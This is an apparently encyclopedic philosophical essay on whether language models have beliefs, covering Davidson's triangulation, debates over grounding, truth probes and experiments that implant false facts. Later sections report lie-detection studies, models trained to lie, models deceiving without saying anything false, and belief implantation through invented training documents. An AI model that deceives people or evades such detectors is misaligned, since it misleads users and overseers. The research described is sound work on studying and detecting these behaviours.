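Davidson developed this idea into an account of how thought is possible, which he called triangulation. Two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses, and this is meant to explain what a thought is about. When a child sees a dog, her response has many causes, including the light reaching her eyes. If a teacher responds both to the dog and to what the child does, the dog is a common cause of their responses, while what happens in the child's eyes is not.

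Triangulation is also meant to explain how anyone comes to understand that she could be wrong. Davidson thought that having beliefs requires understanding this. In his example, someone who expects to find a coin in her pocket is surprised to find none, and realises that her earlier belief was false. An animal can learn to tell things apart and respond to new ones as it did to old ones, but Davidson did not think this was enough for it to understand that it could be wrong. He thought linguistic communication was enough, because two speakers who understand each other must both have the idea of a shared world that can differ from what either of them believes.

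Davidson applied this to computers in his 1990 essay "Turing's Test". Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 replacing the question whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Davidson objected that a computer thinks only if it means something by its answers, and that typed answers can't show that it does. An interpreter would also have to observe what in the shared world causes those answers, and the computer would need a history of dealing with people and objects. He criticised the test for hiding too much of what is outside the machine, rather than for ignoring what goes on inside it, since the interrogator cannot see how the machine's words relate to the things they seem to be about.

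Davidson argues in *Externalisms* that to avoid scepticism we must reject the view that all our knowledge of the world depends on things directly present in individual minds, such as sense data. For him, the senses matter because they allow people to respond to the same things. This is a stronger reason to require sensory contact than the idea that thoughts are made of sensations, which he did not hold. His argument also fills a gap in the case against pure thinkers by giving a reason why a being might need some contact with a shared world before it could think even about arithmetic.

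Several philosophers have questioned Davidson's argument. Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, calls it entirely fallacious. He accepts that a causal connection can be part of a concept, as cases of lookalikes suggest. But other concepts may not require that connection, so a machine without it might still think. Davidson could reply that his argument concerns what it takes to have any beliefs at all. This reply would rely on the claims that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that they could be false, and that only communication can provide this understanding.

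Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, asks whether adding a second individual could make thoughts with content possible if one individual alone cannot have them. It is not obvious how it could. When a child and her teacher both respond to a dog, they also respond to its visible surface and to the light it reflects, so their responses still have several causes in common.

Davidson's argument also seems to imply that babies and dogs have no beliefs, because they can't talk. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads him as claiming only that we can never confirm that creatures without language think. If we read "Turing's Test" similarly, its conclusion would be that a typed conversation can't establish that a computer has beliefs, though the computer might have them.

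### Whether conversation or tool use could be enough

When a user and a text-only model discuss Canberra, they do not both respond to the city. If Australia's government moved, the user might see it on the news, but the model would keep naming Canberra as the capital until someone told it about the move. This alone doesn't show that the model fails Davidson's test, because most people who have beliefs about Canberra have never been there either. They can learn about distant cities from books because they already share many simpler beliefs with other speakers. The model would need some of these simpler shared beliefs before it could have beliefs about Canberra.

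Text might provide a shared object. Suppose a user and a model revise a letter together. She says the second paragraph repeats the first, the model deletes a sentence, and she tells it that it was the wrong one. Each responds to the letter and to the other's response, so they seem to meet Davidson's condition for beliefs about sentences and paragraphs. It is less clear how the model could then form beliefs about cities, because its contact with cities would still be only through words.

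Tools let a model and its users observe more of the same things. A coding agent and a programmer can both run a program and see that it fails. If the agent predicted success and then revises its explanation, it is in quite a similar situation to the person with no coin in her pocket. A user can also show a multimodal model a photograph and discuss it, and a robot could look at the same apple as the person next to it.

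Davidson's demand for a history is harder to meet within one conversation. Training provides a longer history, since people judged many of the model's answers and their judgements changed the model. But when a person checked an answer about Canberra in an atlas, the model was responding only to the question, not to the atlas. Taken strictly, the demand therefore probably rules out beliefs about Canberra in a text-only chatbot. It wouldn't rule them out in an agent that had long worked with people on things that both it and they could observe.

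### Belief that requires experience

Schwitzgebel holds that believing something involves dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, as well as to behave and reason in certain ways. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital would feel surprised to read that the Australian parliament meets in Sydney. On his view, a system with all the other dispositions but no conscious experience would be a borderline case of a believer. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, lists Searle among the philosophers who hold the stricter view that a state can be genuinely about something only if it meets a condition involving consciousness. On this view, ChatGPT has no beliefs at all if it isn't conscious.

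On these views, a text-only model may lack the experience needed for belief, and contact with the world would help only if it produced experience. A pure thinker that was conscious of its thoughts could have beliefs without any senses.

Consciousness could also matter indirectly, through desire. On one theory, to want something to be the case is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system that can't feel pleasure has no desires. If Stalnaker is right that we can't define belief without desire, such a system would have no beliefs either.

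Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if intelligent aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. This seems right, and it suggests that the ordinary concept of belief does not include consciousness. Someone who agrees with Searle could answer that we would be assuming the aliens were conscious, but it is not obvious that we would need to assume this.

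### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we can attribute beliefs to ChatGPT without first choosing a theory of belief. They start from everyday descriptions of what it does. Applied to Canberra, their argument runs:

1. ChatGPT understood the user's question and answered it correctly, as it reliably does with many questions about Australia.
2. If something can be relied on to give right answers to many different questions about a subject, it has some knowledge of that subject.
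3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs about Australia, including that Canberra is its capital.

They use similar steps to argue that ChatGPT has intentions and goals, and conclude that it is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They treat these steps as reasonable inferences that it would take strong evidence to overturn, not as true by definition. We make the same inferences about other people without examining their brains.

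Cappelen and Dever also reject two common reasons for doubt. The first is that ChatGPT is "just autocomplete", which is close to the redescription fallacy. They reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player. The second is that ChatGPT makes strange mistakes. Children make plenty of them too, so such mistakes do not show that a system has no mind.

The main objection is that their first premise relies on appearances. In one sense, a search engine answers questions reliably and correctly, but few people would say that it has beliefs about Australia. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a search engine doesn't understand the questions. But then their argument depends on ChatGPT understanding them, which the sceptic denies and we can't simply observe from the words on a screen.

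Appearances may also be less reliable for chatbots than for people. Shevlin calls chatbots "anthropomimetic", meaning that companies design them in ways that lead users to treat them as human. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that its language model LaMDA was conscious, and published conversations in which it said that it was aware of its existence. Few experts agreed with him. A chatbot's answers about geography are better evidence of knowledge than its talk about feelings is of feelings, because we can check the answers. But sounding like someone who understands is weaker evidence of understanding in a system trained on human conversation than it is in a person.

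Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot literally make assertions. On the kind of account he favours, someone who asserts that it is raining intends a listener to believe it, partly because the listener recognises that intention. The speaker must therefore understand what beliefs and intentions are, which Tiehen thinks requires understanding causes. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he argues that models can't learn about causes from statistics alone. For example, church records from Murcia, Spain, show that between 1600 and 1836 rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This fits the hypothesis that prayer brings rain, but also the more likely one that long droughts led people to pray and tended to end in rain.

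The point about statistics is a good one, but the text that models learn from also contains explanations of causes and reports of what happened when people intervened. Tiehen would need to show that a model can't learn about causes from these. Also, small children answer questions before they understand much about other people's beliefs, so his account of assertion may require too much. Even if he is right, he has only shown that Cappelen and Dever's argument fails. Their conclusion could still be true, since a dog can't assert anything but may believe that there is food in its bowl.

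### Shanahan's caution and useful fictions

In "Talking About Large Language Models", the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues for more care with words like "knows" and "believes". When we ask a model a factual question, he says, we are really asking which words are likely to come next in the kind of text it learned from. He accepts these words as everyday shorthand, as long as nobody takes them too seriously. But he thinks a system has beliefs in the full sense only if it can update them in light of evidence from the world, and that a language model by itself cannot do this. He finds the words more appropriate when a model is part of a larger system that can consult other sources or observe its surroundings.

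For Shanahan, then, the senses matter as a way of checking beliefs. One can also check beliefs against documents, as a historian does. A model that can search a reliable database can do something similar, even if it receives only text.

Others regard talk of a model's beliefs as a useful fiction. On this view, which Millière and Buckner describe as a slightly weaker form of scepticism, models have no beliefs, but pretending that they do can help conversations run smoothly. We pretend in a similar way when we discuss what Sherlock Holmes believes.

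Shevlin doubts that people can keep up this attitude with systems that companies design to seem human. He cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. This shows that many people are not pretending, though they may be mistaken. His more important objection to the theory is that role play usually requires someone to play the role, and an actor has beliefs of her own, so comparing a model to an actor doesn't remove the question of what the model believes.

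### What else a believer has to do

Most of these theories require a believer to do certain things with its beliefs, whether or not it has senses. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that having a belief requires being able to change it. She reasons that people ought to give up a belief when they get strong evidence against it, and that they are only obliged to do what they can do. A chatbot might seem to fail this condition because its weights don't change while people use it.

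Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn within a conversation. If a user shows it good evidence that the Australian government has moved to Melbourne, the model can use that information for the rest of the conversation. The model forgets it afterwards, which they compare to people forgetting some of their beliefs. They add that Helton's argument might rule out standing beliefs stored in the weights while allowing momentary ones. If so, the model would have something less than belief as philosophers usually understand it, which is a lasting state.

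A believer also has to distinguish evidence from insistence. Cappelen and Dever mention that if ChatGPT names the wrong author for a book and a user corrects it, it accepts the correction. Accepting the correction is impressive only if ChatGPT would also resist a false one. If it accepted anything a user said, its answers would reflect the user's beliefs, and we would have little reason to attribute beliefs to it. A believer must also accept the obvious consequences of what she believes. If someone says that Canberra is the only capital of Australia and then books a tour of "the capital, Sydney", we are unsure what she believes.

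Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish these requirements from representation. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world, and that the existing sceptical arguments, including the one from sensory grounding, fail. But they leave open whether models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw part of their evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In a study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, an earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously received offers. Goldstein and Levinstein take this kind of behaviour to suggest that models can reason about other players. It could also show how easily earlier text affects what models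 do.

Coding agents provide better evidence, because they can follow a plan through many steps. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set the agents' goals, that agents often start each session with no memory of the last one, and that training may have given them competing tendencies. The first complication seems the least serious, since employees also work towards goals that other people set. Goldstein and Levinstein think the greatest threat is that models' answers change when the wording changes. A text-only system that answered consistently would have a better claim to beliefs than an inconsistent system with a camera.

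### The model and the character

Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. Suppose a user asks one to think of an object and then tries to guess it by asking questions. When she gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If she regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits. The model had not settled on an object, even though the character claimed to have one in mind.

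The Canberra case is different, because the model will almost always name the same city however often the user asks. But if she asks it to play a schoolboy who is bad at geography, it may say that the capital is Sydney. The schoolboy character believes this, but it doesn't follow that the model does. The helpful assistant that usually answers is also a character in some sense, since engineers use post-training to produce it. "ChatGPT believes that Canberra is the capital" could therefore be about the underlying model, the assistant, or the system in one particular conversation.

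Goldstein and Levinstein consider two ways of attributing beliefs despite such changes. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or one system might pursue a stable goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. The second suggestion fits the schoolboy well if the model uses the fact that Canberra is the capital to choose a believable mistake. The belief would then belong to the model, which would use it both to answer correctly and to play someone who gets the answer wrong. If the model instead produces "Canberra" for the assistant and "Sydney" for the schoolboy through unconnected processes, we could say at most that the assistant believes Canberra is the capital.

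## How belief-like states in models are tested

Researchers can look inside a model to check whether the same stored fact about Canberra underlies both the assistant's answer and the schoolboy's mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this is a better way to study a model's beliefs than relying on its behaviour alone. We can test whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would want it.

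Herrmann and Levinstein want to find an internal representation of truth, a way the model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to determine what it writes. They set four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, each of which is a matter of degree.

| Condition | A state that passes | A state that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the marks are mostly right where the model should know the answer | "Paris is the capital of France" gets the mark for true, and "Penguins can fly" the mark for false | True and false sentences get the same mixture of marks |
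| Coherence: the marks fit together logically and survive rephrasing | "The cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same mark as "The dog is to the left of the cup" | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both get the mark for true |
| Uniformity: the marks take the same form across subjects | A probe that can read the marks on sentences about cities can also read them on sentences about plants | The probe works for numbers but not for cities |
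| Use: the marks affect what the model writes | When researchers switch the mark on "Umbrellas help keep people dry" to false, the model recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain | Switching the mark changes nothing |

None of these conditions is enough alone. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where a representation that seems to track truth may instead track what is widely believed or easy to check online. They can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, they can check whether a model treats the number of stars in the Milky Way as either even or odd, but not both. However, a representation of "true and widely believed" could be coherent too. Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. If a model tracked truth in a different way for each subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like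 representation.

None of the conditions involves the senses. Herrmann and Levinstein set symbol grounding aside in a footnote because they are interested in how beliefs track truth and guide action. This assumes we can test whether a state works like a belief before settling what gives it its content. The assumption is reasonable, but it limits what the tests can show. A model trained on the texts of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary community, which match English texts but mean something else, would have the same internal marks as one trained on English, so we cannot tell from those marks alone what either model's beliefs are about. Someone who thinks a model's words mean nothing to it could accept that a state meets all four conditions and still deny that it is a belief.

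A text-only model's lack of senses also affects which questions researchers ask it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare their accuracy condition to Davidson's principle that an interpreter must take a speaker to be mostly right. They say that we would start interpreting a foreign speaker with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining or there are chairs in the room. A text-only model can't observe either, so researchers begin with facts that its training text contains. Davidson would probably object that this replaces the shared surroundings he thought belief required.

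### The search for a mark of truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Their 6,084 statements covered six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions, and about half were true. They tested each probe on a subject it had not been trained on, so it could not succeed just by learning about that subject, and the probes did well. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, Meta's LLaMA. Their probes were right 69% to 97% of the time, depending on the subject and the layer.

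They then tested the probes on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of results across three layers. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Subject | Ordinary statements | Negations | Negations, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Five of the six probes did worse than guessing on the negations. For the last column, the researchers also trained the probes on the ordinary versions of the test sentences and on negations from the other subject, which helped only a little. They compare the failure to that of an image classifier that learns to recognise cows from pictures of them on grass and then calls a cow on sand a camel. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth in ordinary statements but not in negations. That feature might be whether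 "earth" and "orbit the sun" belong together, regardless of any "not". This would help explain scores below 50%, but a probe that responded only to this feature should have scored even lower.

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that doesn't require anyone to label sentences as true or false. They paired each sentence x⁺ with its negation x⁻ and trained a probe p to make this quantity as small as possible:

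(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 every time. The method often identified true sentences with more than 80% accuracy, slightly better than the models' own answers. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple sentences and their negations, it scored between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest score the method allows. In two of the three layers they report, the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". It gave sentences without "not" an average of at least 0.97 and sentences with it an average of at most 0.04, which satisfies the formula almost perfectly whether or not the sentences are true.

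Later researchers claimed to have found directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones more generally. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negations may depend more on the language model than on the probe. It also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that in layers 4 to 10, probes trained on simple affirmative statements almost always ranked false negations above true ones. In the middle layers, similar probes worked well on both affirmative statements and negations. This suggests that the model takes account of "not" only after several steps of processing. That doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from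 layers near the end.

Many of these researchers hope to catch models lying, which is a harder test of whether a probe has found what a model believes. *Did You Lie?* compared several detectors on models that had been told to lie and on 13 models that had been trained to. When models were prompted to lie, the detectors did better on more capable models, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. Some detectors may therefore respond to the instruction to lie rather than to a conflict between what the model says and what it believes. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, also found that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. There is now better evidence that models separate true sentences from false ones, but researchers do not yet have a dependable way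 to read a model's beliefs.

### Implanting a false fact

Another approach is to give a model a new belief and see what else changes. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The network then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which one would expect it to do if it had acquired the belief.

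Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, one at a time. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, they used a language model to write about 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles, from an imaginary world where the fact was true. They trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the fact in Llama's prompt and editing its weights directly.

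They tested whether the model applied each fact in related tasks, whether it held to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the fact resembled that of a true one. For the cake example, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

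| Method | Spreads to related tasks | Survives challenge | Looks true to an ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the fact in the prompt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Editing the weights | Mostly not | No | Mostly not |
| Training on invented documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These results hold for most of the facts but not for the most absurd ones. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. With more plausible facts, the trained models often defended them and cited details from the invented documents. Asking a different trained model to think for longer before answering made little difference.

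The prompted model's results are a reason for caution about truth probes. The model used the false fact in its work, and an ordinary probe classified the fact as true, but the model often gave it up when challenged. The probe may have detected what was true according to the prompt. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The researchers point out that detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of this.

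These experiments test belief more directly than a single question does. A model that answers "450°F" may have learned only which number follows a certain question. Someone who believes that cakes should be baked at 450°F will also set her oven to it, expect ovens to wear out sooner and defend the figure when a friend doubts it. Because the claim is false, the model is unlikely to have learned these consequences from ordinary recipes. But it may have learned some of them from the invented documents, which the researchers based on detailed descriptions that included possible implications of the claim. The evidence would be stronger if the tests used only consequences that no document mentioned.

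### Unstable answers and measures of confidence

When superficial rewording makes a model's performance drop sharply, sceptics infer that its earlier success depended on familiarity rather than understanding. But Millière and Buckner point out that a model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. An unstable answer is therefore evidence against a belief only after researchers have ruled out other causes, such as rewording that changes the question's meaning.

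People's choices also change with wording, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981. Levinstein and Herrmann mention one defence of these people, which is that the wording gives them information about the situation. A similar defence might apply to a model that answers differently when a question sounds like part of a joke, but it would not apply to one that says Canberra is Australia's capital when asked one plain question and denies it when asked another.

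Researchers sometimes treat varied answers as a sign that the model has only partial confidence in any of them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine three ways of measuring this confidence. To find out how sure a model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, researchers can:

- ask it how confident it is, and take its answer of "75%" as the measure;
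- ask who directed the film 100 times, and count how often it names Fincher;
- ask whether it is true or false that Fincher directed it, and read off the probability the model gives to the word "True".

Keeling and Street think models may well have degrees of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also think it quite possible that none of the three methods measures these degrees of confidence. If so, most published claims about models' confidence would be false, even if models have it.

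Each method is open to doubt. A model may report a different confidence figure each time. Even if 80% of the statements to which it gives 80% confidence are true, this doesn't show that the figures describe its own state. Stephanie Lin and colleagues observed that a model could achieve this by imitating a person who is good at judging such things. Counting answers doesn't rely on the model's report, but the count depends partly on how much randomness engineers build into the choice of each word. The probability of the word "True" may reflect how people usually answer questions of that form, as well as anything about Fincher.

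A different problem with reading confidence from a probe is that the probe can turn a model's activations into accurate probabilities that play no part in what the model does, which is why the condition of use matters. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a woman whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing whatever he says, but her forecasts are not his beliefs, and he buys shares according to his own.

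### Attitudes without a verdict on belief

Chalmers proposes propositional interpretability as a way to continue this research without first deciding whether models have beliefs. It aims to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to do this. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. And if it represents that a war has started, we still need to know whether it takes this to be true, is only supposing it, or has it as a goal.

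His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might show that its goal is to win, that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and that it therefore aims to make that move. A fuller log would also record the system's reasons.

Chalmers thinks existing methods can contribute to such a log but are far from producing one. An ordinary probe tests for a single statement, which someone has to choose in advance. Jiahai Feng and colleagues went further in 2024 by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together these can recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. Sparse autoencoders find many concepts without anyone naming them beforehand, but they don't usually show how the concepts combine into a statement.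 The reasoning that models write out is already in sentences, but it often misdescribes what led to the answer.

Chalmers avoids disputes about whether AI systems have minds by using a broader notion of attitude that doesn't require one. Even a thermostat has attitudes in this sense, because it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. This is a sensible way to organise the research, and such attitudes could be very useful for predicting what a system will do. But finding them in a language model wouldn't settle whether it has beliefs, since few people think that thermostats do. Chalmers treats the question of belief as a separate project, and suspects that some of the dispute is about which of several notions deserves the word "belief". He thinks a stable wrong answer suggests that the model has a false belief. When the answer depends on the prompt, he suggests that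 the model may be "in-between believing", Schwitzgebel's term for a state that people can also be in.

Chalmers's proposal still raises some questions about grounding. If what a state is about depends on the system's surroundings, a log that records only what happens inside the system can't show whether an attitude is about H₂O or XYZ. He suggests using facts about the surroundings where researchers know them, and otherwise replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". This would be enough for most practical purposes.

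### Which failures a camera might fix

Several of these failures don't come from a lack of senses. Seeing more robins would not teach a model what "not" does in a sentence, and people who can see robins show a similar effect. *What BERT is not* (2019) describes a 1983 study in which Fischler and colleagues measured the N400, an electrical brain response that is sensitive to how well a word fits what came before. After "A robin is not a", the response still indicated that "bird" fit better than "tree". The participants surely knew that robins are birds, so someone can have that belief even if a stage of their processing ignores "not". Giving a model a camera also seems unlikely to fix contradictory answers or unstable reports of confidence.

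Missing senses could matter more for errors that experience would correct. Someone who bakes a cake at 450°F may see it burn, while a text-only model depends on a person to report the result. A lack of practice might also explain models' poor ratings of bodily movement. The accuracy condition could easily miss such weaknesses because it covers only subjects researchers already expect the model to get right.

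The experiments with probes and implanted facts described here used models that work with text, so they can't show whether models with cameras do better. A little evidence about concepts comes from a model that also processes images. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Chalmers notes that other bridges could activate it too, so being able to process images had not made the feature precise. Slocum and colleagues gave their models tools to carry out some tasks, but did not compare the beliefs of these models with those of models without tools.

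For a fair comparison, researchers would implant the false baking temperature in two models that differ only in whether they can process images. They would give the image-processing model photographs of cakes burnt at 450°F and the other a written description of the same cakes. If the false belief were equally easy to correct in both, this would suggest that the content of the evidence matters more than whether it comes as images or text.
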